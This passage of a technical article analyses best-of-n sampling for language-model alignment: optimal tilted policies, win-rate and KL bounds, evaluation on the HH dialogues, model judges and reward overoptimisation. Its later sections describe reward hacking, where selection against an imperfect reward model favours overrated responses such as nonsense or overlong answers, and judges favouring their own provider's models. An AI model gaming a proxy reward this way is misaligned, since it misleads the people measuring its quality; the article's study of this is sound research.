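The optimal curve is also an upper bound for models with only a few possible responses. For any policy on such a model, we can spread each response's probability evenly over its stretch of the interval. This changes neither the KL divergence nor the win rate, and it gives a policy that the continuous problem already covers. Beirami and colleagues conjectured that the curve from the two best-of-n formulas is an upper bound for best-of-n. The optimal curve is less than a point higher and is proven to be an upper bound for every policy.

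To compare the optimum with best-of-2, we need the c that gives a KL divergence of log 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193 nats. Solving numerically gives c ≈ 2.29 and a win rate of 1.113 − 0.437 ≈ 0.676. The same calculation for larger n gives the following figures. The last two columns are for a method that keeps sampling until a response reaches a reward threshold.

| n | KL (nats) | Optimal win rate | Best-of-n win rate | Gap (points) | Threshold win rate | Threshold method's average draws |
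|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 67.6% | 66.7% | 0.92 | 58.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 0.40 | 73.5% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 89.0% | 88.9% | 0.08 | 85.0% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.01 | 92.0% | 6.3 |

For large n, the gap between best-of-n and the optimum shrinks roughly as 1/(2n³).

### Why best-of-n falls only slightly short

Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n Qⁿ⁻¹, which equals n exp((n − 1) log Q). It is therefore also a tilted policy, but it tilts by the logarithm of the quantile. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) drew this connection in *BOND*. In the continuous case, best-of-n is the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem when the reward is log Q and β = 1/(n − 1).

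When Q is close to 1, log Q is almost equal to Q − 1, so the two tilts nearly agree for the best responses. As n grows, best-of-n puts almost all its probability on those responses, so the disagreement on other responses matters less.

At n = 2, best-of-n still differs visibly from the optimal policy. Best-of-2 gives the very worst responses zero probability and doubles the probability of the very best. At the same KL divergence, the optimal policy reduces the probability of the very worst responses to about a quarter of its original value and multiplies that of the very best by 2.5. Sessa and colleagues point out that the logarithm puts more weight on avoiding bad responses than on seeking out excellent ones. This is slightly too cautious for maximizing win rate, but it lowers the win rate by less than a percentage point.

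Recovering that percentage point is hardly worth the effort. An operator who knew Q exactly could sample from the optimal policy by accepting each draw with probability exp(c(Q − 1)) and redrawing after each rejection. At 0.193 nats this would take about 2.5 draws on average, against two for best-of-2, and estimating Q would take additional samples. Best-of-Poisson approximates the optimal policy with less computation by choosing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. Averaging powers of Q over a Poisson-distributed exponent gives an exponential in Q, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the result is practically equivalent to the optimal tilted policy.

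### Sampling until a response is good enough

Other simple selection rules do noticeably worse. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with *rewind-and-repeat*, which draws one response at a time and returns the first whose reward reaches a threshold. Let w be the probability that a single draw reaches it. The method then samples from the top fraction w of the reference distribution. As with any procedure that samples until a response lands in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the log of the set's probability:

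KL = log(1/w).

The returned response's quantile is uniformly distributed between 1 − w and 1, so its average, which equals the win rate, is 1 − w/2.

A KL divergence of 0.193 nats corresponds to w ≈ 0.82. At that setting the method rejects the worst 18 per cent of responses and treats the rest alike, which gives a win rate of 58.8 per cent. Its improvement over 50 per cent is about half that of best-of-2 at the same KL divergence, because it does not favour excellent responses over acceptable ones.

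Rewind-and-repeat does better than best-of-n when the two are compared by number of draws. It needs 1/w draws on average, so w = 0.25 gives an average of four draws and a win rate of 87.5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for best-of-4. However, its KL divergence is also higher, at 1.39 nats compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n makes better use of KL divergence and rewind-and-repeat makes better use of compute. They leave open how to design a method that is good at both.

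These figures assume that the operator can set a suitable threshold for each prompt. With a single raw-reward threshold, the first draw might pass on an easy prompt, while no draw might ever pass on a hard one. Because win rate is a concave function of KL divergence, this variation between prompts also lowers the average win rate at a given average KL divergence. The number of draws is also unpredictable. With w = 0.25, about one request in eighteen needs more than ten.

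The method's KL divergence is easy to estimate, even if w is unknown. If the method took M draws, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate, taken as zero when M = 1. The term 1/i appears in the sum only if the first i draws all failed, which has probability (1 − w)ⁱ, so the expected value of the sum is (1 − w)ⁱ/i added over all i, which equals log(1/w). A single run gives a very noisy estimate, but an evaluator can average over many runs.

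### Different policies with nearly the same win rate

Policies with similar trade-offs can still differ in what they return. Beirami and colleagues show this with the three-response model from the previous section, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. The midpoints of the three stretches give calibrated rewards of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. (The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, which does not match its own definition.)

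| Policy | Worst | Middle | Best | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.445 | 71.7% |
| Optimal tilt | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.445 | 72.4% |
| Rewind-and-repeat, rejecting only the worst | 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.357 | 65.0% |

Best-of-4 and the optimal tilt have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, and their win rates differ by less than a point. But the optimal tilt returns the worst response five times as often as best-of-4 (4.1 per cent against 0.8) and the best one noticeably more often. Rewind-and-repeat is clearly worse than both, and worse even than best-of-3, which has a win rate of 68.3 per cent at 0.315 nats.

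There is a limit to how different the solutions in this example can be, although Beirami and colleagues remark that they can be very different. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that if a policy stays within the optimal policy's KL budget and its expected reward is at most ε lower, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/β. With calibrated reward, this limit is c times the gap in win rate. Here c is about 4.3 and the gap is about 0.008, so best-of-4 is within about 0.03 nats of the optimum. A rare response can still become several times rarer within that distance, which matters if the response is harmful.

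### How much reward a given KL divergence allows

Win rate has a natural maximum, but raw reward may not. Mroueh therefore asks how far any policy can raise the average of a reward r at a given KL divergence. The main assumption is that r is *sub-Gaussian* under the reference policy, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance σ². For every policy π, the result is

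E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ σ √(2 KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

The proof starts from a standard inequality for KL divergence. For any t > 0,

t (E_π[r] − E_ref[r]) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[ exp(t(r − E_ref[r])) ].

The sub-Gaussian assumption says that the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2 KL)/σ gives the bound.

No algorithm can beat this limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy was produced. Mroueh notes that a policy can exceed it only if the reference policy's rewards have heavier tails. If those tails are sub-gamma, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence.

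When rewards are exactly normal, the policy tilted by raw reward attains the bound, and best-of-n comes close. Best-of-2 raises the average reward by 0.56 standard deviations, out of a possible 0.62 at the same KL divergence, and best-of-16 raises it by 1.77 out of a possible 1.92. Both achieve a little over 90 per cent of the maximum.

We can also apply the bound to the calibrated reward, whose variance is 1/12 when it is uniform. This gives a rule simple enough for checking published claims:

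win rate ≤ 0.5 + √(KL/6).

At 0.193 nats the rule gives 67.9 per cent, while the exact maximum is 67.6 per cent. The rule becomes looser as KL grows and is useless above 1.5 nats. It also holds for averages over prompts and for models with few responses, provided that the judge ranks responses by a score and the opponent is the reference policy. If someone reports a 75 per cent win rate at 0.2 nats under these conditions, at least one of those numbers is wrong, perhaps because of sampling error.

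### The result for very long responses

Yang and colleagues also compare best-of-n with the policy tilted by *raw* reward, which is the target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They prove that the two become equivalent in a certain limit, under strong assumptions:

- The reference model is memoryless, so it draws each of the m tokens independently from one fixed distribution.
- The reward of a response is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens.
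- The number of samples is n = exp(mδ), so it grows exponentially with the length of the response, and δ is the KL budget per token.

As m grows, the frequency of each token in the winning response approaches its probability under the tilted policy. Best-of-n and the tilted policy therefore earn the same reward per token in the limit, and the ε/β bound shows that the KL divergence between them, divided by m, goes to zero.

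This result allows the total KL divergence between the two policies to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m. That is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests when it calls the divergence vanishingly small. The total probably does grow, roughly as half of log m, because the total reward of a best-of-n winner varies by an amount that hardly depends on length, while the total reward under the tilted policy varies in proportion to √m.

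The required number of samples is also far too large to be practical: n would be about 485 million for 200 tokens and a budget of 0.1 nats per token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* removes one unrealistic assumption by letting each token depend on a limited stretch of preceding text, but its result still requires an additive reward and exponentially many samples. Most reward models score the response as a whole rather than adding up local scores.

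Mroueh offers a bound for finite n when rewards lie between −M and M. It says that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy with a budget of log n nats is at most

√(2π) (M/β) (e^(2M/β) − 1) / √n.

The bound grows with n, despite the √n in its denominator. A tilt by rewards in this range can produce at most 2M/β nats, so e^(2M/β) must be at least n. For uniformly distributed rewards and n = 4, the bound is about 360,000 nats, while the true value is 0.42. The bound therefore does not help show that the two policies are close.

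The same paper on models with memory also shows that, for a single draw from a continuous distribution, best-of-n equals a policy tilted by raw reward if and only if the reward density decays exponentially below some maximum. In that case, the raw reward is a rescaled log Q plus a constant. For other reward distributions, the match is only approximate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximation under strong assumptions, in which the matching β falls roughly as σ/√(2 log n), so going from 16 samples to 1,000 lowers β only from about 0.42σ to 0.27σ.

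This condition may explain a numerical result that Yang and colleagues call striking. They generated random reference distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, best-of-n was never more than 0.01 nats from the policy tilted by raw reward, for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the distance stayed below 0.5 nats. Their reward is the logarithm of a random probability distribution. If they generated that distribution in the usual way, by rescaling uniform random numbers to sum to one, its logarithms are distributed exponentially below a maximum, which is the case in which best-of-n and the tilted policy coincide. The two are further apart for normally distributed rewards, with a distance of about 0.29 nats at n = 16.

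For a practitioner, Gui's result is the stronger support for best-of-n. It holds at every n, needs no assumption about how tokens or rewards combine, and gives the exact shortfall from the best possible trade-off.

### What near-optimality leaves out

If the reward model ranks responses wrongly, best-of-n is close to optimal only for the wrong ranking.

Gui and colleagues also assume a judge who always prefers the response with the higher reward, as Zhang and Ranganath note. Real judges are less consistent. A general formula, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, covers both cases. The optimal policy is the reference policy multiplied by

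exp( E_{y′}[ Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) ] / β ),

and then rescaled, where y′ is an opponent's response and Ψ is an increasing function. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the formula gives the policy with the best win rate for its KL divergence. With a perfectly consistent judge and the reference policy as opponent, this is the tilt by Q. If Ψ is the inverse of the logistic function and the Bradley-Terry model holds, it gives the tilt by raw reward.

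The two tilts become similar when a Bradley-Terry judge gives each response a nearly even chance of winning. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, so the chance of winning then rises almost linearly with the raw reward. For normally distributed rewards, best-of-n would still achieve a little over 90 per cent of the largest possible improvement in win rate, but the shortfall would no longer vanish quickly as n grows.

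KL divergence is also a crude measure of side effects. Best-of-n and the optimal tilt both leave the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses unchanged, so none of their KL divergence comes from changes unrelated to reward. But anything that correlates with reward will shift too. Mroueh's inequality applies to any numerical property of a response, and at best-of-16's 1.84 nats it allows the average length to shift by up to 1.9 standard deviations, if lengths are sub-Gaussian. In experiments with trained models, Gui and colleagues found large changes in response length that their estimates of KL divergence did not reflect. An evaluator should therefore measure length and other important properties directly.

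Finally, win rate may be the wrong goal. Gui and colleagues acknowledge this for cases where reward has an absolute scale, since a narrow win and a large one should then count differently. Suppose the three responses in the earlier example save a user 0, 1 and 10 hours. At a KL divergence of 0.445 nats, best-of-4 saves 4.1 hours on average and the policy with the best win rate saves 4.6. Tilting the reference policy by hours saved raises the average to 5.1, although the win rate is only 69.5 per cent and the policy returns the response that saves no time 15 per cent of the time. Zhang and Ranganath show that under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of objective makes no difference without a KL penalty, because every version favours the same best response. When KL divergence is limited, an operator has to decide whether to aim for frequent wins or large ones.

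## Measuring gains on dialogue preference data

The win-rate formulas so far treat the reward model as the judge. To learn whether people would prefer the selected responses, an evaluator has to collect comparisons and count the wins. Each point on a plot of win rate against KL divergence takes these steps:

1. Choose prompts that the reward model did not see in training.
2. Run the policy under test on each prompt. For best-of-n, this means n draws and one selection.
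3. Draw a separate response from the reference policy, or take one from some other fixed opponent.
4. Show both responses to a judge, without revealing their sources, and record a win, tie or loss.
5. Average the results over the prompts, counting a tie as half a win.
6. Work out the KL divergence on the same prompts.

Repeating this for several values of n, or for several values of β with a trained model, gives a curve.

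### The Helpful and Harmless dialogues

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, usually called HH, are a common source of prompts and preferences. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still describes them as a standard benchmark for alignment research.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by having crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness task, the workers asked for help with anything text-based and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response. Each conversation continued from the response the worker picked, so the later turns of a harmlessness dialogue often follow harmful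 text from the model.

The collection described in the paper has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. For 52,000 of the helpfulness comparisons, workers talked to a best-of-n sampler, most often with n = 16. The collection has no ties because Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference.

Researchers can use the training pairs in a preference dataset to train a reward model, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss. For example, in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small Google model on HH pairs and kept the version that best predicted held-out preferences. The test dialogues can serve as prompts for evaluation, with the final response removed so that each policy can write a new one.

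The labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of a sample of comparisons, compared with 77 per cent in the earlier summarisation project. If each comparison had a correct answer, and both groups picked it independently and equally often, 63 per cent agreement would mean that each group was right about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect reward model would then match only about three-quarters of the labels. The workers also did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with broken web links.

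Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked GPT-4 to judge HH pairs four times each. For some pairs, GPT-4 favoured the response that the worker had rejected. The workers may have been right in some of those cases, since GPT-4 has its own biases. Liu and colleagues then removed toxic, ambiguous and defective pairs and tested ten published reward models on what remained. Accuracy on the mixed test set ranged from 46 to 80 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

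The harmlessness labels are also only relative. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the responses that the data records as the less harmful choice. Only 11.8 per cent were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the danger. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model failed to give a usable answer, and 43.7 per cent were harmful but less so than the alternative. A reward model trained on these pairs might therefore learn to reward confused answers. A high win rate against the recorded choices is also weak evidence of a good policy, because most of those choices are poor responses.

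Evaluators should report the two halves separately. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other. A single average can therefore hide a large gain on one half and a loss on the other.

### Fixed opponents

Leaderboards compare many models, so they usually match each one against the same strong opponent instead of its own reference policy. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, which uses 805 instructions and a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. For each instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's response, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

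Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started from 200,000 queries to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. They used a language model to score the queries on qualities such as specificity and complexity, then kept 500 from 250 high-scoring topics. The benchmark pairs each model's responses with those of a baseline model, originally GPT-4-0314. A judge model writes its own solution first, then rates each pair on a five-point scale. It rates each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

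A fixed opponent makes results from different reference policies comparable, but the size of a gain then depends on how strong the opponent is. Suppose that response quality is normally distributed and that the opponent's average is two standard deviations above the reference policy's, so the reference policy wins 8 per cent of the time. An improvement that would raise the win rate against the reference policy from 50 to 74 per cent raises the win rate against this opponent from 8 to only about 20 per cent. The best-of-n formula n/(n + 1) and the limit 0.5 + √(KL/6) don't apply here, because both assume that the opponent is the reference policy.

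### Testing the reward model first

Best-of-n depends on the reward model, so it makes sense to test that model before spending money on judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for this with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished queries from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

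Malik and colleagues checked whether these scores predict performance in best-of-16 sampling. They drew 16 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model, had each of 113 reward models pick one, and graded the picks on seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average grade of its picks was 0.87. Most of the seven tests cover mathematics, coding, facts and instructions that a program can check. Only AlpacaEval resembles open-ended dialogue, so the result is weaker evidence about performance in conversation.

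*Cheems* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese reward models, measures human preferences more directly. Human annotators scored all 32 responses to each of 87 instructions, which allowed a direct test of best-of-32. The human-labelled benchmark predicted the results better than versions labelled by GPT-4o. Predicting best-of-n results is much harder for individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its ranking of reward models and their ranking in best-of-n, and 0.09 for two older datasets adapted for the same purpose.

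A reward model's accuracy can overstate how well it works for best-of-n, because there it has to choose among the best responses in a batch. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores.

### Why the selecting reward cannot be the judge

The win rate is n/(n + 1) when measured by the same score that selected the response, even if that score is meaningless. If an operator gave every possible response a fixed random number and selected the highest of eight samples, the win rate by those numbers would still be 89 per cent, but people would notice no improvement.

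Win rate is usually defined in terms of a reward. Mudgal and colleagues, for example, define a win as a higher reward than the reference response gets. This makes it easy to overlook that, with best-of-n, win rate is informative only if the reward comes from a different source than the one used for selection.

A small model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that the proxy reward and the true reward of the reference policy's responses are both standard normal, with a correlation of ρ = 0.61. For two random responses, the probability that the two rewards agree on which is better is

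1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π ≈ 0.71.

This is a plausible accuracy for a reward model on dialogue data. Pythia-6.9B, one of the reward models Liu and colleagues tested, scored 72 per cent on their cleaned mixed test set.

We can write the true reward as ρ times the proxy reward plus independent noise with variance 1 − ρ². If M is the highest of n proxy rewards, the selected response's true reward averages ρM, and the chance that it beats a fresh reference response is Φ(ρM/√(2 − ρ²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Averaging over M gives the win rate. For n = 8, M averages 1.42, so the selected response is on average 0.87 standard deviations better than a typical one. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment:

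| n | Win rate by proxy reward | Win rate by true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 74.3% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 79.3% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 86.3% |

At n = 8, the proxy reward overstates the win rate by nearly 15 points. The example is also optimistic, because its errors are purely random. A real reward model makes systematic errors, and selecting for high reward can favor responses that benefit from them. The true win rate may then level off or fall as n increases.

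### Human, model and gold-reward judges

Human judges are the natural choice when the goal is to please people, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Random inconsistency pulls the measured win rate towards 50 per cent. If a judge picked the worse response one time in five, regardless of the pair, the true win rate of 74.3 per cent in the example would be measured as 64.6 per cent. Such errors shrink the measured differences between policies without reversing them, but a systematic bias can make the worse policy appear better.

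A *gold* reward model is one whose scores the researcher treats as the truth. It costs almost nothing per comparison, which makes it useful for studying large n, but its results reflect human preferences only to the extent that the gold model does. Bai and colleagues used a related check. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first model and evaluated it with the second. This check can reveal errors that arise from chance features of the first half, but not errors that both halves share, such as those caused by crowdworkers' taste for long answers.

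Most recent evaluations use a language model as the judge. The best recent test of this practice is Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026). They had five models re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which users had picked a winner. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also ranked the nine systems in the data by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the human one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Finally, they checked whether each judge found the same winner as the human votes in the 23 pairs of systems where those votes showed a clear one.

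| Judge | κ with human votes | τ with human ranking | Same verdict in both orders | Clear winners found | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 85.8% | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83.0% | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 87.6% | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89.4% | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 78.5% | 14 | 7 |

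Agreement on single comparisons was low for every judge. The κ values are low partly because the judges could declare a tie but the users in this sample never did, so every tie counted as a disagreement. But Han and Kim's figures imply that even where their three cheapest judges all picked a winner, each disagreed with the voter on roughly a third of the comparisons.

Two of the judges got nearly every clear winner right despite low agreement on single comparisons, because much of the noise in individual votes averages out over a hundred comparisons. GPT-6 Luna was right about only half of the winners it found, and more comparisons would not fix that. The larger Anthropic models matched the votes less closely than the small one, so an evaluator can't assume that a stronger model is a better stand-in for users. The stronger model may apply different standards, and Han and Kim note that matching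 the votes closely doesn't make a verdict correct.

A second judge adds limited protection because judges tend to disagree with voters on the same comparisons. All three cheap judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8 per cent of the comparisons they decided, whereas independent errors would produce 3.5 per cent. Some of this shared disagreement must come from voters with unusual tastes. Han and Kim also cite the Arena team's analysis of 1,460 comparisons from 2026, in which users agreed with a unanimous panel of twelve judges only 60.6 per cent of the time.

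Judges may also favour particular models. In Han and Kim's data, three of the five judges rated their own provider's systems more favourably than the voters did. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. This bias should mostly cancel out when best-of-n is compared with its own reference policy, because both responses come from the same model, but it won't cancel out against a fixed opponent from another company. If the reward model was trained on one language model's labels and a closely related model acts as judge, the two language models probably also share some mistakes.

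I would want a few hundred human comparisons on the evaluator's own prompts before trusting any of these judges to support a claim about human preferences.

### Ties, order, length and temperature

Papers differ in how they count ties. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) counts a tie as half a win. Mudgal and colleagues' definition counts it as a loss, and Gui and colleagues' definition counts it as a win. The choice makes no difference with continuous rewards, but judges often declare ties. A policy with 50 wins, 30 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 65 per cent if ties count as half a win, 50 per cent if they count as losses, 80 per cent if they count as wins and 71 per cent if they are dropped.

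Agreement rates also depend on whether ties are included. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, cites a 2023 study of model judges in which people agreed with one another about 63 per cent of the time with ties included and 81 per cent without them. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports how ties were treated.

Model judges can also change their verdict when the two responses swap places. In Han and Kim's study, this happened in between 11 and 22 per cent of comparisons, counting switches to or from a tie. The usual remedy is to judge both orders and call the result a tie if the verdicts conflict. Randomising the order needs only one judgement per comparison and removes the bias on average, but it leaves more noise.

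Length is harder to deal with. When Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's baseline model with its own normal responses, its win rate was 22.9 per cent when asked to be concise and 64.3 per cent when asked to be as detailed as possible. If a reward model and a judge both favour long answers, best-of-n could therefore raise its win rate just by selecting longer ones.

Their solution is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the response, how difficult the instruction is, and the difference in length. The length term is

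φ · tanh(Δ/s),

where Δ is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ is a fitted coefficient. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences add little. Setting this term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions gives the *length-controlled* win rate, an estimate of the result if both responses had the same length. In the verbosity test, it ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

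The correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 per cent just by changing the requested length. The correction can also remove real improvements, since some questions deserve a longer answer. An evaluator should report the plain and length-controlled win rates and the average response lengths.

Sampling settings matter because they are part of the policy. When Bai and colleagues stopped using top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, the gaps between their models' scores changed. They thought a change in the crowdworkers might also have contributed. The opponent should use the same temperature and other sampling settings as the n candidates. *RM-Bench* (2024), by contrast, measures best-of-n against greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This is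 a reasonable baseline for a user, but part of the measured difference comes from switching from greedy decoding to random sampling. A simple check is to run the evaluation with n = 1, where the win rate against the reference policy should be close to 50 per cent.

### How precise is a win rate?

Suppose that best-of-8 wins 743 of 1,000 comparisons, one for each of 1,000 independent prompts. The standard error is

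√(0.743 × 0.257 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 71.6 to 77.0 per cent. Near 50 per cent, the margin is 3.1 points for 1,000 prompts and 4.4 points for 500. Ties make it slightly smaller.

Comparing two methods takes more data than measuring one method's win rate. If one method wins 74 per cent of the time and the other 76, on separate sets of prompts, each set needs about 3,600 prompts before the difference reaches the usual threshold for significance. Using the same prompts for both methods usually reduces the number needed, because a hard prompt tends to affect both. The evaluator should then calculate the difference on each prompt and find the standard error of those differences.

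Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the noise from sampling but not the variation between prompts, so adding new prompts usually improves the estimate more. In HH, one conversation typically yields about four comparisons, and prompts cut from the same conversation are not independent. If 1,000 prompts came from 250 conversations and results within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error would grow from 2.7 points to 3.4. Taking one prompt from each conversation is the simplest way to avoid this.

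The same average win rate can also come from very different patterns across prompts. A policy that always wins on half the prompts and changes nothing on the other half has a win rate of 75 per cent, and so does one that wins three-quarters of the time on every prompt. None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge. With Han and Kim's least reliable judge, a million comparisons would give a very precise estimate of how often the judge prefers the policy's responses, but not of how often those responses are better.

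### Estimating KL divergence for a trained model

Best-of-n has a formula for the horizontal axis, but a trained model doesn't. Its KL divergence has to come from samples. For each prompt, the evaluator draws a response y from the trained model π, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under π and under π_ref, and takes the difference:

L = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x).

The average of L over samples from π, not π_ref, is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. Both models must use the sampling settings of the policies under comparison. With top-p sampling, the reference policy gives some tokens zero probability, and the divergence is infinite if the trained model can produce any of them.

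Individual values of L vary a lot, and some are negative even though the KL divergence never is. If π can produce everything π_ref can, the average of π_ref/π = e^(−L) under π is 1. If L is also roughly normal with mean K, its variance must be about 2K. The standard error from N prompts with one response each is therefore about √(2K/N), plus a contribution from real differences between prompts.

At K = 0.2 nats and N = 1,000, the 95 per cent margin is about 0.04 nats. With 100 prompts it is 0.12, so the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.32 nats and is wider than best-of-2's divergence from the reference policy. The error matters most at small divergences, where the win-rate curve is steep. Near best-of-2, the optimal curve rises by about 0.44 points for every 0.01 nats, so an error of 0.04 nats corresponds to nearly two points of win rate. At 10 nats the margin for 1,000 prompts is larger, about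 0.28 nats, but the curve is so flat there that the error hardly affects the win rate.

One way to reduce the noise without more samples is to calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, which Mudgal and colleagues call the tokenwise KL divergence, and add these values up along the sampled response. The expected total is the same, but the estimate is usually less noisy because each position's term no longer depends on which token was sampled there. This method requires probabilities for the entire vocabulary.

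The other is to average L + e^(−L) − 1 instead of L. The added terms, e^(−L) − 1, have an expected value of zero, so the estimate stays unbiased, and the estimate can never be negative. Under the normal approximation, the variance of the averaged quantity is e^(2K) − 1 − 2K. This halves the standard error at 0.2 nats but increases it above about 0.6 nats. At 10 nats the estimate is useless because rare responses with an enormous e^(−L) dominate the average.

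Charts that compare trained models with best-of-n therefore mix estimates with upper bounds. Mudgal and colleagues, for example, estimate the KL divergence of trained models from log-probabilities and use log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The estimates can be too high or too low, while the bound has no sampling error and is never too low. On short or repetitive responses, where the bound is loose, the chart may place best-of-n too far to the right and make training look better than it should. Replacing the bound with the average of d_n(ε) removes most of that disadvantage, and error bars in both directions show whether the remaining gap is larger than the noise.

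## Choosing n when the reward model is imperfect

With a perfect reward model, the only reason to limit n would be the compute that sampling requires. Real reward models are imperfect, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. As n grows, true reward therefore tends to rise at first, while the extra samples mostly add better responses, and then to fall as overrated responses are selected more often.

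Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to a kind of nonsense that makes up 0.1 per cent of the reference policy's responses. Best-of-n selects the nonsense whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Measured by true quality, the win rate against the reference policy is 80 per cent at n = 4, peaks at 94 per cent around n = 31, and falls to 37 per cent at n = 1,000, which is worse than no selection. The reward model picks the better of two random responses 99.8 per cent of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem.

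Random noise in the scores can't explain such a fall. In the Gaussian example of the previous section, noise made the true win rate rise more slowly than the proxy win rate, but didn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which selection favours responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

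### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

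For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

R is the gain over the reference policy, and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.) The α term describes the early gain, and the β term describes the loss that builds up as n increases.

The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result accurately. A formula with two free constants can fit many curves, so this prediction is better evidence for the formula than the original fit.

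Reinforcement learning followed a different law, with its own constants:

R = d(α − β log d).

This curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails for very small divergences, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

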